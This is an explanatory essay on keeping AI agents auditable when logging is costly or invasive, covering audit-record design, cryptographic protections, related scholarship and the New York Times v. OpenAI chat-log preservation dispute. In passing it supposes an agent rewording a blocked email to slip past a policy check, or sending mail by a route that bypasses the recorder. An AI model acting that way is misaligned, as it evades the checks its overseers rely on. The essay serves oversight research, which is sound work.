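# Keeping AI systems answerable when auditing is costly or intrudes on privacy

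## What an audit of an AI system needs, and why privacy and cost stand in its way

An audit of an AI system is an independent, evidence-based check of whether the system or the people who run it met a stated standard. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* that finance, health care and public policy already accept audits as a way for an institution to show that it is well managed. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 extends the practice to AI by requiring logs of how high-risk systems operate and documentation of how their makers built them.

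Audits matter more once companies use AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools to do things like send email, query a database, delete a file or pay an invoice. A reader can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but some of an agent's actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. An agent is answerable if other people can later establish what it did, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible. To do that they need records, which cost money to keep and expose the people who appear in them. People disagree about whether the expense and exposure are objections to auditing itself or only to careless ways of keeping the evidence.

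### The email that disclosed too much

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, build their argument on a simple case. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of a member of staff. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. According to Nian and colleagues, nobody could say with confidence in most deployed systems what happened, whether the agent broke a rule, or who or what was responsible. They base that judgement on published tools and open-source projects and did not examine commercial deployments, where a company may keep better logs than outsiders can see.

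A tool call is one request by an agent to a tool, together with the arguments the agent passes in and the result that comes back. Accountability is the ability to determine whether the agent kept a rule and to assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for accountability. The stored evidence is the audit record, and auditing is the examination of that evidence. Computer security has long had a similar concept, the *audit trail*, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines as a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct the events around an operation from start to finish.

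A good record doesn't by itself make anyone accountable. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, stresses that audits produce information, which regulators, courts or citizens must then understand and use. Nian and colleagues claim only that there is no accountability without auditability, which is compatible with his point.

Auditability is also different from explanation. Explaining an AI system means making its decision process understandable to a person, while Verma and colleagues count a system as auditable if outsiders can evaluate it systematically, whether or not anyone can explain its inner workings. An auditor of the email needs the text, the recipient and the approval, but not an account of why the model preferred one sentence to another. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, go further and exclude the model's written reasoning from their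 recording system. They argue that such reasoning varies between providers and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that providers may forbid customers to log it. Without it, however, an auditor has less evidence for judging whether the agent misread an instruction or disregarded it.

Live monitoring is also closely related to auditing. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe it as observing agents in operation, detecting failures and intervening before things go wrong. For example, a monitor tries to stop an agent from sending a bad email, while an auditor reviews what happened afterwards. The same software can support both, because a check that sits between the agent and its tools can also log each of its decisions. But a company that blocks bad emails and keeps no records cannot later show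 what it blocked, or why it let the others through.

### What a useful record holds, and whom it exposes

Security logs are customarily expected to record at least a few basic facts about each event. *AU-3 Content of Audit Events*, Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's local version of a widely used NIST control, lists the type of event, its time and place, its source, its outcome and the identity of the people involved. For the email, the log might record only that the agent used the mail tool at 14:07 on behalf of a named employee and that the message went out. An auditor could not tell from this entry whether the email disclosed too much.

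An auditor needs fuller entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues record eight things about every action: the action the model proposed, the checks applied to it, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent consulted, the software version, and the chain of delegation. The table applies the most important of these fields to the email.

| Field | What an auditor can learn | What else the field contains |
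|---|---|---|
| Arguments | The recipient, the text, the database query | A customer's personal details; what the company asks its outside supplier |
| Results | Whether the disclosed fact came from the customer database or the outside service | Every record the query returned, including those of customers the email never mentions |
| Approvals | Who approved the email, when, and what text was on the screen | A log of an employee's decisions at work |
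| Retries | Whether a policy check stopped an earlier draft | The stopped draft, possibly worse than the final one; clues to the company's filtering rules |
| Delegations | Which person or agent began the task | The company's partners and the internal layout of its systems |

Retries and delegations are easy to overlook. Suppose, as Nian and colleagues do, that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, and that the agent then reworded it and got a human's approval. If the record contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent properly corrected the first one or found a way round the check. Or suppose that one agent handed the task to another, which called the outside service through a third party's add-on. A log of that call identifies its immediate executor but not whoever set the task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends logging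 the caller's identity, the task description, the authorisation used, the time and the outcome for every handover between agents.

An audit also needs to know how entries are connected. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends linking the source of each piece of information to the arguments it is used in, the output that follows and the later steps that rely on it. With these links, an auditor can trace the disclosed fact from a row in the database to a line in the email, but anyone else who obtains the record can trace the customer's data the same way.

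Concerns about privacy and cost affect what logging standards recommend recording. OpenTelemetry is an open project that publishes common formats for the logs software emits. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* includes an example in which an agent calls a tool named "get_weather" with the argument "Paris" and receives "rainy, 57°F". Even for calls like this one, the conventions make recording the arguments and the result optional and warn that they may contain sensitive information. They also advise against recording the model's instructions, the user's messages and the model's output by default, because of storage cost, regulation and the need to control access to user data separately from operational data. A company that followed the defaults would have a record that its agent used an email tool, but not the contents of the email. OpenTelemetry also offers the option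 of storing the content elsewhere under separate access controls and keeping only a reference in the log.

Security standards also reflect the conflict between auditing and privacy. Open Security Architecture, a site that reproduces the NIST controls, notes under the same control AU-3 that an audit trail can reveal personal information, especially if it records inputs. An optional addition to the control limits the personal details in audit records to those identified in a privacy risk assessment. Trade secrets get into the record the same way. The agent's instructions may set out how the company prices its goods or handles complaints, and the agent's queries to a supplier may reveal the company's plans.

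Storage is only part of the cost, because someone also has to secure the record and read it when a complaint arrives. Agents that work for hours or days make thousands of tool calls, and perhaps five of them bear on the email. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, argue that as agents do more work faster, the bottleneck shifts from producing results to auditing them, and that even with tools that show every event, a reviewer still has to work out which events mattered.

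A company might try to protect privacy and cut costs by recording less, but it has to choose what to record before it knows what the complaint will be. If it requires prior approval for every email to a customer but doesn't record approvals, an auditor can't use the record to show a breach or rule one out, however many other events the company has logged. Nobody can later recover information that left no trace. A cautious auditor therefore wants the company to record everything, even though a cautious privacy officer or finance director wants it to record as little as possible.

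### Three different things called an audit

People use the word "audit" for at least three activities, and the objections from privacy and cost bear on them unequally.

Reconstructing an incident means finding out what happened with one particular email to one customer on one day. The privacy objection is strongest here. Nobody knows in advance which email will go wrong, so the company must keep evidence about thousands of customers whose emails were fine. It must also pay to record every run, though an auditor may open only a handful of the records.

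Testing a model's general behaviour can show, for example, how often an agent of this type leaks customer data, but it can't settle what happened with yesterday's email. The typical method, Diakopoulos writes, is to feed a model many inputs and look for patterns in the outputs. Verma and colleagues cite the best-known audit of a system's overall pattern of decisions, in which the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. A tester of the email agent could invent a thousand customers and count the leaks, without exposing real customers' data. Privacy becomes a concern again if the tester wants more realistic evidence. Diakopoulos prefers data donated by real users to data from simulated users because it reveals better information. The stronger objection is that some tests require the model's internal parameters, source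 code or training data, which raises concerns about trade secrets and security. Most of the expense is computing time and expert labour, and it grows with the number of tests but hardly at all with the number of emails the company sends.

A compliance check asks whether an organisation had proper rules and followed its own procedures. Under the AI Act, as Verma and colleagues describe it, independent organisations known as notified bodies assess certain high-risk systems by examining technical documentation and risk management. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Victor Ojewale and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record suited to such checks, which ties each technical decision about a model to its owner, its approvals and any waivers. This kind of check can be done largely without customers' data, and it mostly exposes confidential business documents and employees' names.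 The burden is paperwork, and Verma and colleagues report that developers tend to regard documentation as time-consuming and optional. A company with a flawless approval policy could pass the check and still send the email.

### Four ways to protect a record

Proposals for easing the conflict rely on four standard techniques from cryptography. All of them are older than AI agents.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The common method SHA-256 turns text of any length into 32 bytes. If someone alters one digit of an account number in the stored email, the fingerprint changes completely, so an auditor who has the original fingerprint will notice the change. She can't recover the email from the fingerprint.

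A *digital signature* ties data to the holder of a secret key. A manager approves the email by signing its exact text with a key that only she has. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the company later attaches her signature to a different email. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend using such a signature for the approval field rather than a line of text with the manager's name.

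*Encryption* scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The company might encrypt each email in its record under a separate key and, after the complaint, give the auditor the key to one. Revealing chosen entries while keeping the rest unreadable is called selective disclosure. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their system for an auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand and should be able to read only those three.

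A *commitment* fixes data now and lets their owner reveal them later. For example, on Monday the company adds a long random number to the entry "approved", hashes the two together and publishes the hash. On Friday it gives the auditor the entry and the number, and the auditor repeats the calculation to confirm that the entry has not changed. Without the random number, anyone could hash the field's few possible values, such as "approved" and "refused", and see which one matched.

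None of these techniques can make a company record an event. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they guarantee the integrity of the events they record, but not that every event reaches the recorder. If the agent sent the email by a route that bypassed the recorder, the auditor would find an intact record that didn't include the email.

### The positions in dispute

People who object on privacy grounds argue that a record full enough to reconstruct every email is itself a growing store of personal data, and that for some uses nobody should create one. Their argument draws on data minimisation, the principle in data-protection law that nobody should process more personal data than they need for a stated purpose.

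Those who object to the cost argue that companies run so many agents, doing so much, that recording, securing and reading everything would cost more than the answers are worth. Srikumar and Nguyen make a similar point when they write that no mature infrastructure exists for monitoring agents at the present scale, but they are writing about live monitoring and complain that the infrastructure is arriving too slowly.

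Nian and colleagues argue that cost and privacy constrain evidence design, which means deciding what to record, in what form, how long to keep it and who may see it. They see neither as a reason to abandon auditing, and propose selective recording, redaction, encryption and hashed summaries as remedies. They acknowledge that they have not established which privacy-preserving methods leave a record good enough to audit.

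## The case for redesigning the evidence

Put as premises and conclusions, the argument of Nian and colleagues against giving up auditing runs roughly like this:

1. An agent that sends email, deletes files or makes payments can cause harm that people discover only afterwards.
2. To hold anyone accountable for the harm, an auditor must establish what the agent did, whether that broke a rule, and who was responsible.
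3. An auditor can establish all this only from trustworthy evidence that meets five conditions.
4. Therefore, there is no accountability without auditability.
5. Badly designed evidence can be expensive and invasive.
6. Better designs reduce the expense and the exposure while preserving accountability.
7. Therefore, cost and privacy are reasons to redesign the evidence and not to give up auditing.

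Someone who objects to the records on privacy grounds can accept everything down to the fourth line. She might reply that if accountability requires these records, companies shouldn't use agents for some tasks at all, and the argument doesn't rule that out. The main dispute is over the claim in the sixth line that better designs exist and keep enough evidence.

### What an auditor has to establish about the email

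According to Nian and colleagues, a defensible audit ends in a verdict with five parts:

*V* = (action, context, comply or violate, responsible party, integrity guarantee)

A complete verdict on the email from the opening example might read as follows. The agent sent this text to this address. It did so after a policy check had stopped an earlier draft and a manager had approved a new one. The email broke a company rule against sending account numbers to outsiders. Responsibility runs from the agent through the manager to the employee who set the task. A signature made at the time of sending protects the record. Each of these five parts needs its own kind of evidence, which is why there are five conditions.

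*Action recoverability* means that an auditor can reconstruct what the agent did. Measuring it takes two numbers, because a log can omit whole events or omit details of the events it records. Suppose the agent took five steps that matter: it queried the customer database, called the outside service, tried to send the draft that the check stopped, obtained the approval and sent the final email. If the log records only the query, the call and the final email, its coverage is 3/5, or 60%. If an auditor needs four details of each step (the tool, the time, the arguments and the result) and the entries give only the tool and the time, the log's fidelity is 2/4, or 50%. The company could raise coverage to 100% by logging the tool and the time for the other two steps, but the auditor still wouldn't know what the email contained.

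*Lifecycle coverage* concerns the phases of the run, which here are the research, the blocked attempt, the approval and the sending. The log above covers two of the four. Nian and colleagues also count the steps inside the missing phases, since a log that covers 90% of phases may have missed a single step or a thousand. They leave open how to interpret a log with no approval phase, which could mean either that nobody approved the email or that nobody recorded the approval. The software may have to mark the beginning and end of every phase to distinguish the two.

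*Policy checkability* means that the record shows whether the agent followed a rule. It covers only structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check from recorded fields, such as "this tool needs prior approval". Each check has one of three results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the question is undecidable from the record. If the company has four such rules and the record is sufficient to decide three of them, the score is 75%, whether or not the agent complied.

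*Responsibility attribution* means that an auditor can trace an action back from whatever carried it out to the person who started it. If an employee uses an agent, which uses a second agent, which calls the outside service through a third party's add-on, then under the main measure a record that identifies everyone except the employee fails for that action. When several agents jointly produce a result, there may be no single chain, and the auditor has to recover a network of influences instead.

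*Evidence integrity* is assurance that nobody has altered the record, on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can edit the log unnoticed. At level 1, the log accepts only additions, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but individual entries have no cryptographic protection. At level 2, each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so a change to one entry breaks its link with the next. At level 3, a digital signature lets an outsider check the record without relying on the company's system. The protection has to start early. If the company sends an email on Monday and signs the log on Friday, after a complaint, the signature can reveal changes made since Friday but not those made earlier in the week.

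The other four conditions depend on integrity, because an altered record could appear to satisfy all of them. Nian and colleagues reviewed existing work and found no approach that met all five conditions, and only two that offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

### Why privacy is not a sixth condition

Nian and colleagues consider whether anything is missing from the list. Some candidates are already on it, such as timeliness (the delay between a breach and the moment when the record makes it detectable), which they count under policy checkability. Privacy limits how a company may collect, keep and redact evidence, but it isn't part of the verdict. An auditor could reach a sound verdict about the email even if the record wrongly exposed every customer in the database.

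Classifying privacy as a constraint seems right, but that alone doesn't show that privacy is no reason to give up auditing. A budget is a constraint on building a bridge and does nothing to hold the bridge up, yet it can be too small for any bridge that would stand. Similarly, data-protection law might rule out every record that meets the five conditions for a given use. Anyone who argues that privacy is no reason to give up auditing has to show that some record satisfies both the conditions and the constraint.

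The classification also shapes the definition of auditability. An agent's run counts as auditable if seven measures, drawn from the five conditions, reach thresholds that suit the deployment. Nian and colleagues point out that an auditable run remains auditable if every measure stays the same or improves. So recording more can never count against a company under this definition, which sets a minimum for the record but no maximum. The definition also leaves out the cost of auditing. The time needed to verify a record is only a "diagnostic" measure, so a system can qualify as auditable even if checking its records takes very long.

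The same gap appears in the Auditability Card, a short form proposed for developers to publish with their agents. Its six questions cover the actions recorded, the phases, the rules a machine can check, the chain of responsibility, the protection against tampering, and what happens when logs are missing. None of them covers whose data the record contains, who may open it, or when the company will delete it, so a company could answer all six well even if its own privacy officer would refuse to approve the record.

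### The reply to "too costly or too invasive"

Nian and colleagues reply in one paragraph, conceding that poor evidence design can be expensive or invasive and naming six remedies. The table applies these remedies to the email.

| Remedy | What the company might keep | What the record might no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| Selective recording | Database queries, outside calls and sent emails, but no trivial steps | Anything important in a step that looked trivial |
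| Policy-scoped schemas | Only the fields that a written rule needs, such as the approver and the time | Facts that matter under a rule nobody had written yet |
| Redaction | The email with names and account numbers blanked out | Whether a blanked detail was the one that should have stayed private |
| Encryption | The whole email, readable only with a key | Nothing, as long as the key survives and its holder hands it over |
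| Hashed summaries | A fingerprint of the email | The text, unless somebody else has a copy |
| Recovery from little metadata | The text, without a log of which agent wrote it | Whether anyone approved it; authorship becomes an estimate |

The remedies have different benefits. Selective recording and policy-scoped schemas save storage and reduce exposure by discarding evidence. Encryption protects customers but discards nothing, so it saves no storage, and someone has to manage the keys. It is therefore odd that Nian and colleagues describe all six remedies as ways to "reduce cost while preserving accountability". Encryption adds some expense, and whether the other remedies preserve accountability depends on what they discard and what the auditor later needs.

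Three pieces of evidence accompany the list of remedies. A layer of software that checks and records each tool call added a median delay of about 8 milliseconds. Auditors can partly recover who did what when conventional logs are missing. Software developers have made digital signatures practical on a large scale. These findings are relevant to speed, lost logs and tampering, but they don't measure how much any of the remedies reduces a customer's exposure or how well an audit goes afterwards. The objection that auditing is invasive is therefore answered with techniques but no measurements.

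### What one missing field does

The most exact support for redesigning evidence is a proposition that Nian and colleagues call "not a deep result". Checking a structural policy requires certain fields. If one of them is missing from every entry that could have contained it, the policy is undecidable from the record, no matter how many other events the company has logged. In symbols, let *F* be the set of fields that a policy π requires, and let *R* be the set of fields that an auditor can recover from the relevant entries of the record *L*. If *R* lacks any field in *F*, then π(*L*) = ⊥, where ⊥ means "undecidable".

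A rule might forbid an agent that has read customer records from calling an outside service until it has stripped out the personal details. To apply the rule, an auditor needs to know whether the data were customer records, in what order the steps happened, where the call went and whether the details were stripped out. If the company logged sixty events with everything except whether the details were stripped out, the auditor could see that the agent read the records at 14:02 and called the service at 14:04. But the log would be the same whether or not the agent stripped out the details at 14:03. A thousand more entries of the same kind wouldn't show whether the agent complied, but a single yes-or-no field recording whether it stripped out the details would.

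(Strictly, the proposition holds only for rules that need all of their fields to yield any answer. If a rule demands both a manager's approval and sending during office hours, an email sent at three in the morning has broken it, whatever became of the approval field. A company can avoid the difficulty by splitting such a rule in two.)

The result supports redesign because it shows that a record can be useful without being large. A company could write down its rules, list the fields that each one needs, and record only those fields. The yes-or-no field takes up hardly any space and reveals almost nothing about any customer. For rules of this kind, a record designed to minimise data would be nearly the same as one designed for auditing.

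But the proposition is only that an auditor needs the required fields, not that they are enough. Suppose the software that strips out personal details missed an account number. It would still have logged "yes", and the auditor would conclude that the agent complied. To discover the mistake, she would need the text that the agent sent to the outside service, which the slim record omits.

The recipient's original complaint, that the email disclosed information it should not have, raises a larger problem because it is about meaning, which no yes-or-no field can settle. Nian and colleagues say that their framework cannot decide rules such as "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer", and they list how to include such rules as an open problem. Their motivating example for auditing therefore depends on a kind of rule that their formal result doesn't cover. To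 check such a rule, the auditor probably has to read the email. She may be able to do so here, since the recipient has a copy and a fingerprint in the log could confirm that it is genuine. If the recipient had welcomed the information and deleted the email, the fingerprint would be of little use.

Designers also can't always know which rules to plan for. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law-review article on decisions made by computers, explains why American law is often vague on purpose. Legislators may disagree on details, be unable to foresee the circumstances, or want to find out what works. Courts then settle the meaning later, one dispute at a time, so an auditor may learn which rule applied to an email only after the agent has sent it. Kroll and colleagues therefore advise programmers to build systems that others can review, as well as meeting the current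 specification. They warn that an oversight body can't be sure of ever certifying a property that the system wasn't designed to let anyone certify. A company that records only what the present rules require saves money and protects privacy, but it gives up the chance to answer questions it hasn't thought of yet.

### Whether a feasible design keeps enough evidence

Even if all six remedies work as described, a company that uses them may not keep enough evidence to reach a verdict, and the verdict may not be worth what the evidence costs. Nian and colleagues offer three blocks of evidence, covering the time before, during and after an agent's run, but none of them shows that the company would keep enough or that the verdict would be worth the cost.

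They use a program to scan agents' code for security flaws before the agents run. In six well-known open-source projects it made 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. Almost two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. They reason that a system which fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible but, as they acknowledge, indirect. The raw count also needs caution, because only 134 of the 617 findings were in the program's highest tier of confidence. When they ran a later version on a seventh project, an AI assistant called OpenClaw, automatic triage dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms, mostly because the program had flagged privileges that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions. In any case, the scan is evidence that good records are rare, not that they are affordable or compatible with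 privacy.

The experiment on running agents is more relevant, but the layer of software that caused so little delay stores the full arguments and output of every tool call. For our email, that means the entire text and every customer record the database returned. The experiment therefore shows that a company can keep an invasive record without slowing its agent much. Nian and colleagues recommend redaction, encryption and hashed summaries to protect privacy, but they didn't test whether someone could reach a verdict from a record reduced in this way. The answers to the cost and privacy objections thus rely on two different records, and we don't know whether one record could answer both. Even the full record had a gap, since it identified whatever carried out the action but only part of the chain of people and agents behind it.

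The recovery experiments try to identify, after a run, which agent wrote which passage of a text. Nian and colleagues say this kind of recovery can neither check whether a rule was followed nor repair a tampered record.

They also acknowledge that all three blocks rely on tools they built themselves, and that independent replication would strengthen the case. They did not run a complete audit, in which someone measures all five conditions on one deployed system and reaches a verdict. That would require a deployment with known violations, a full set of records and an evaluator, and they leave it to future work. They give no guidance on where to set the thresholds in their definition. Without thresholds, there is no agreed standard for whether a redacted log keeps "enough" evidence, so no one can test the claim that it does. They accept that full audit records can conflict with data minimisation,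 and they leave open which methods of protecting privacy would be adequate.

Anyone making this case would also need to weigh the benefits. A bank may gladly pay for a complete record of the payments its agents make, but a shop whose agent answers questions about opening hours might never learn enough from its records to justify storing them. The current argument rests on the assumption that both systems should be answerable, and covers only how to make them so.

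The fact that some records are expensive and invasive still doesn't show that companies should stop keeping records. It is reasonable to expect a critic to say which use she has in mind and why none of the remedies would help there. But the defender also has to give one example of a record that passes the privacy test and still supports a verdict. So far, the premise about better designs is a promising conjecture.

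### Earlier versions of the argument

The idea is older than AI agents. Kroll and colleagues argued for making accountability part of a system's design from the start, because the tools available while people are building a system are far more powerful than any they can add later. They disagreed with the view that the way to control automated decisions is to publish the source code and the data. Often nobody can publish them, because they contain private information or trade secrets, or because they would show tax cheats, for example, how to avoid an audit.

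Kroll and colleagues' main example is the lottery the US State Department uses to allot 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Applicants sometimes suspect that the draw is rigged, and programming errors and lax management did lead the department to announce incorrect results for the 2012 fiscal year. Yet the department can't publish everything, because many applicants don't want anyone to know that they applied. Kroll and colleagues propose that it publish a commitment to its software long before the draw and another commitment to the applications. It would also publish a zero-knowledge proof, which would show mathematically that this software, applied to these applications, produced the announced winners, without revealing anything else. If a dispute arose, a court could order the department to open the commitments.

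This is nearly the argument made in 2026: privacy determines the form of the evidence, and the audit still goes ahead. Kroll and colleagues also argue that an audit can be worthwhile without full access. Courts decide cases on partial information every day, because they exclude hearsay and illegally obtained evidence and keep some juvenile records sealed. Kroll and colleagues are more guarded about cost than Nian and colleagues are. They note that their methods can be inefficient for some applications, and that whoever writes a policy requirement must consider what a given level of accountability costs. This leaves open the possibility that a high cost is a reason to demand less accountability, as well as a reason to look for a cheaper design.

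The lottery is a favourable case, though. A statute fixes the rules, everybody knows what a correct draw would be, and with some care the department can make the software give the same result each time it runs. The commitments work only if the system captures every interaction with its surroundings as an explicit input. An email agent that queries a database and an outside service has many such interactions, so the company would again have to keep a very full record, even if it kept that record sealed. Even for the lottery, Kroll and colleagues admit that it's hard to prove that the department added no fictitious applicants. The proof covers only the applications that went in, so somebody still has to establish that they were the right ones.

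Kim (2017) replied directly in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from wider social processes and not from the code. Kroll and colleagues had already conceded part of this. Their basic method shows that a decision-maker applied an announced rule consistently, but they say that a consistent rule may still be a bad one. Similarly, in the case of the email, if the company's policy allowed its agent to send any customer's address to any supplier, perfect evidence would show that the agent had fully complied.

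A year later, one of the same group, Kroll (2018), argued in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that it is a category error to claim some software is too complicated to understand. When outsiders can't find out how a system works, he argues, it is because of a choice by the people who designed or run it, who have power over the people it affects. He calls it malpractice to fail to make a system's results reproducible when they ought to be. If the company in our example can't say who approved the email, it is because someone chose not to log approvals or didn't bother to decide. His argument also suggests some suspicion towards a company that cites its customers' privacy when it refuses to give an auditor records, since the refusal may protect the company as well. The privacy worry may still be sincere and correct, but this is a reason to have someone other than the company judge it.

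Kroll does not think good records are sufficient, since the responsible authorities may fail to act on them. He also called the design of systems that support record-keeping and respect privacy and security an active research area with many important open questions. Eight years later, Nian and colleagues report that the problem remains open in much the same way.

A weaker claim is easier to defend, which is that good design makes the trade-off between accountability and privacy milder but doesn't remove it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) presents a framework for using technical tools to control much more precisely who learns what. It claims that these tools can expand the *Pareto frontier* between privacy and performance, the set of best available compromises where more of one means less of the other, but it doesn't present them as complete solutions. Suppose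 a company now has to expose a thousand customers' records to answer a question about one email. With better tools it might expose ten, but it would still have to choose between exposing those ten and settling for a vaguer answer that exposes nobody. Nian and colleagues write as if good design lets a company keep full accountability while cutting cost and exposure, but the evidence they have gathered fits the weaker claim better.

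### A record of releases

Recording something other than the agent's individual actions can ease the trade-off. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes a ledger, suited to compliance checks, of how an organisation chose, trained, tested, released and monitored a model. In one of its scenarios, a bank's chatbot advises a customer about mortgages, and the bank's underwriters later tell the customer that the recommended product is unsuitable. The paper's list of what the bank needs to know to investigate covers which version of the model was running, which instructions and settings it used, who approved the release and whether anybody made an emergency change, but not the conversation itself.

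Nian and colleagues credit this design with strong protection against tampering and with naming the people responsible. They criticize it for recording events such as the start of a training run or the completion of a deployment, but leaving out tool calls, retries and handovers between agents. In the case of the email, an auditor could learn who had cleared the agent for use with customers and on what conditions, but nothing about what the agent sent.

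That limitation also makes the design cheap and less intrusive. A company releases a new version of its agent far less often than the agent sends an email, and the entries concern employees and business decisions much more than customers. For some questions, such a ledger would be enough. If the trouble began with a version that the company released without the required tests, an auditor could learn this from the ledger without opening a customer's file.

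Another scenario shows the limits of this. A health system uses an assistant to draft notes after patient visits, and its safety office finds a cluster of late follow-ups to abnormal test results. The investigators want the version history and the approvals. They also want to know how often clinicians accepted the assistant's suggestions with hardly any changes, which they can learn only if someone recorded what the clinicians did with their patients' notes.

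## The privacy case against keeping the record

Once the health system has a record of what its clinicians did with patients' notes, people can use it for things the safety office never intended, which they couldn't do if the record didn't exist. A thief can copy it, a lawyer in a malpractice case can subpoena it, and a new manager can use it to rank clinicians by speed.

A company that keeps a record can promise to guard it, but keeping that promise depends on its future managers and the courts as well as its own good faith. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says that if OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, really cared about privacy, it wouldn't collect all this data to begin with. He adds that a big part of data minimisation is not keeping data longer than you need them.

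An audit record is also an unusually bad place to store personal data. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) describes how the data get there when an agent sends an email. Software has to check the recipient before the email goes out, and the company has to keep proof of what the software decided. The simplest design therefore copies the address, subject and text into a log whose linked hashes would expose any deletion, and companies keep such logs for years. This puts the data that the law protects most in the part of the system that is hardest to erase. It also exposes the email's contents to every future auditor, whereas the check exposes them only briefly and to one party.

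Oswal, who is building a commercial system for governing agents, also criticizes the usual remedies, hashing and encryption. If the company hashes everything, the software has no readable content to check against its rules. If it encrypts the email, the party under audit usually holds the key. That may not reassure a customer whose details leaked, since only the company that leaked them can read the record.

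### The order to stop deleting

The best evidence of what can happen to stored conversations comes from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train AI models, and other news organisations brought similar suits. The plaintiffs also wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles for users. The evidence was in users' conversations, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days of a user deleting them.

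In January 2025 the news organisations asked the court to stop the deletions. Magistrate Judge Wang, who handles the case's disputes over evidence, at first refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything. She asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI replied that users had asked for these deletions and that many privacy laws around the world provided for them. By May it still hadn't told her that it had set anything aside or would do so without an order. On 13 May she ordered it to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

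OpenAI (2025) wrote to Wang the next day that the order made it disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people. Two days later, Wang declined to reconsider. In June OpenAI took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, arguing in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) that the order overrode its users' own privacy decisions and that nothing in the record justified such a sweeping measure. Stein upheld the order on 26 June, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025).

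According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company had to keep deleted chats from users of the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and from most customers who connect their own software to its models. But the order didn't cover the versions for large businesses and universities. So if someone with a free account told ChatGPT about an illness and then deleted the chat, OpenAI still had to keep it.

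The duty to save newly deleted conversations ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) is an agreement between the two sides, though OpenAI later presented the change as a victory that restored its users' control. OpenAI must still keep the deleted conversations it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep saving conversations from accounts associated with a list of web domains that the news organisations had named, wherever the users are. OpenAI says the stored conversations are secured and that only a small, audited legal and security team can open them.

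### Twenty million conversations

The dispute then moved to conversations that users hadn't deleted. In a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI, the news organisations say they first requested a sample of 120 million conversations from the two years to November 2024 (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They accepted OpenAI's figure of 20 million as a first step, and OpenAI then refused to hand over the full sample.

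OpenAI's chief information security officer objected in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) that the conversations were highly personal and came from people with no connection to the lawsuit. OpenAI had offered to search the sample and hand over only chats that might contain text from the newspaper's articles. It had also offered summary data on how people used ChatGPT. The Times rejected both offers. A Times spokesperson told Fox News, in *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*, that no user's privacy was at risk because OpenAI itself would anonymise the chats and a protective order would restrict their use.

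Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with names and other identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that she also rejected the plan to search first. Stein upheld her order in January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the conversations, given the protections in place.

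Searching the logs first and disclosing only the relevant entries might be a good compromise for a single incident, but the news organisations also wanted to measure how ChatGPT behaved in general. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, one of their questions was how often it made up statements and attributed them to a newspaper. A search for the text of real articles would miss those conversations. Measuring how often something goes wrong also requires counting the conversations in which it didn't, so the conversations of people with no connection to the dispute were part of the evidence.

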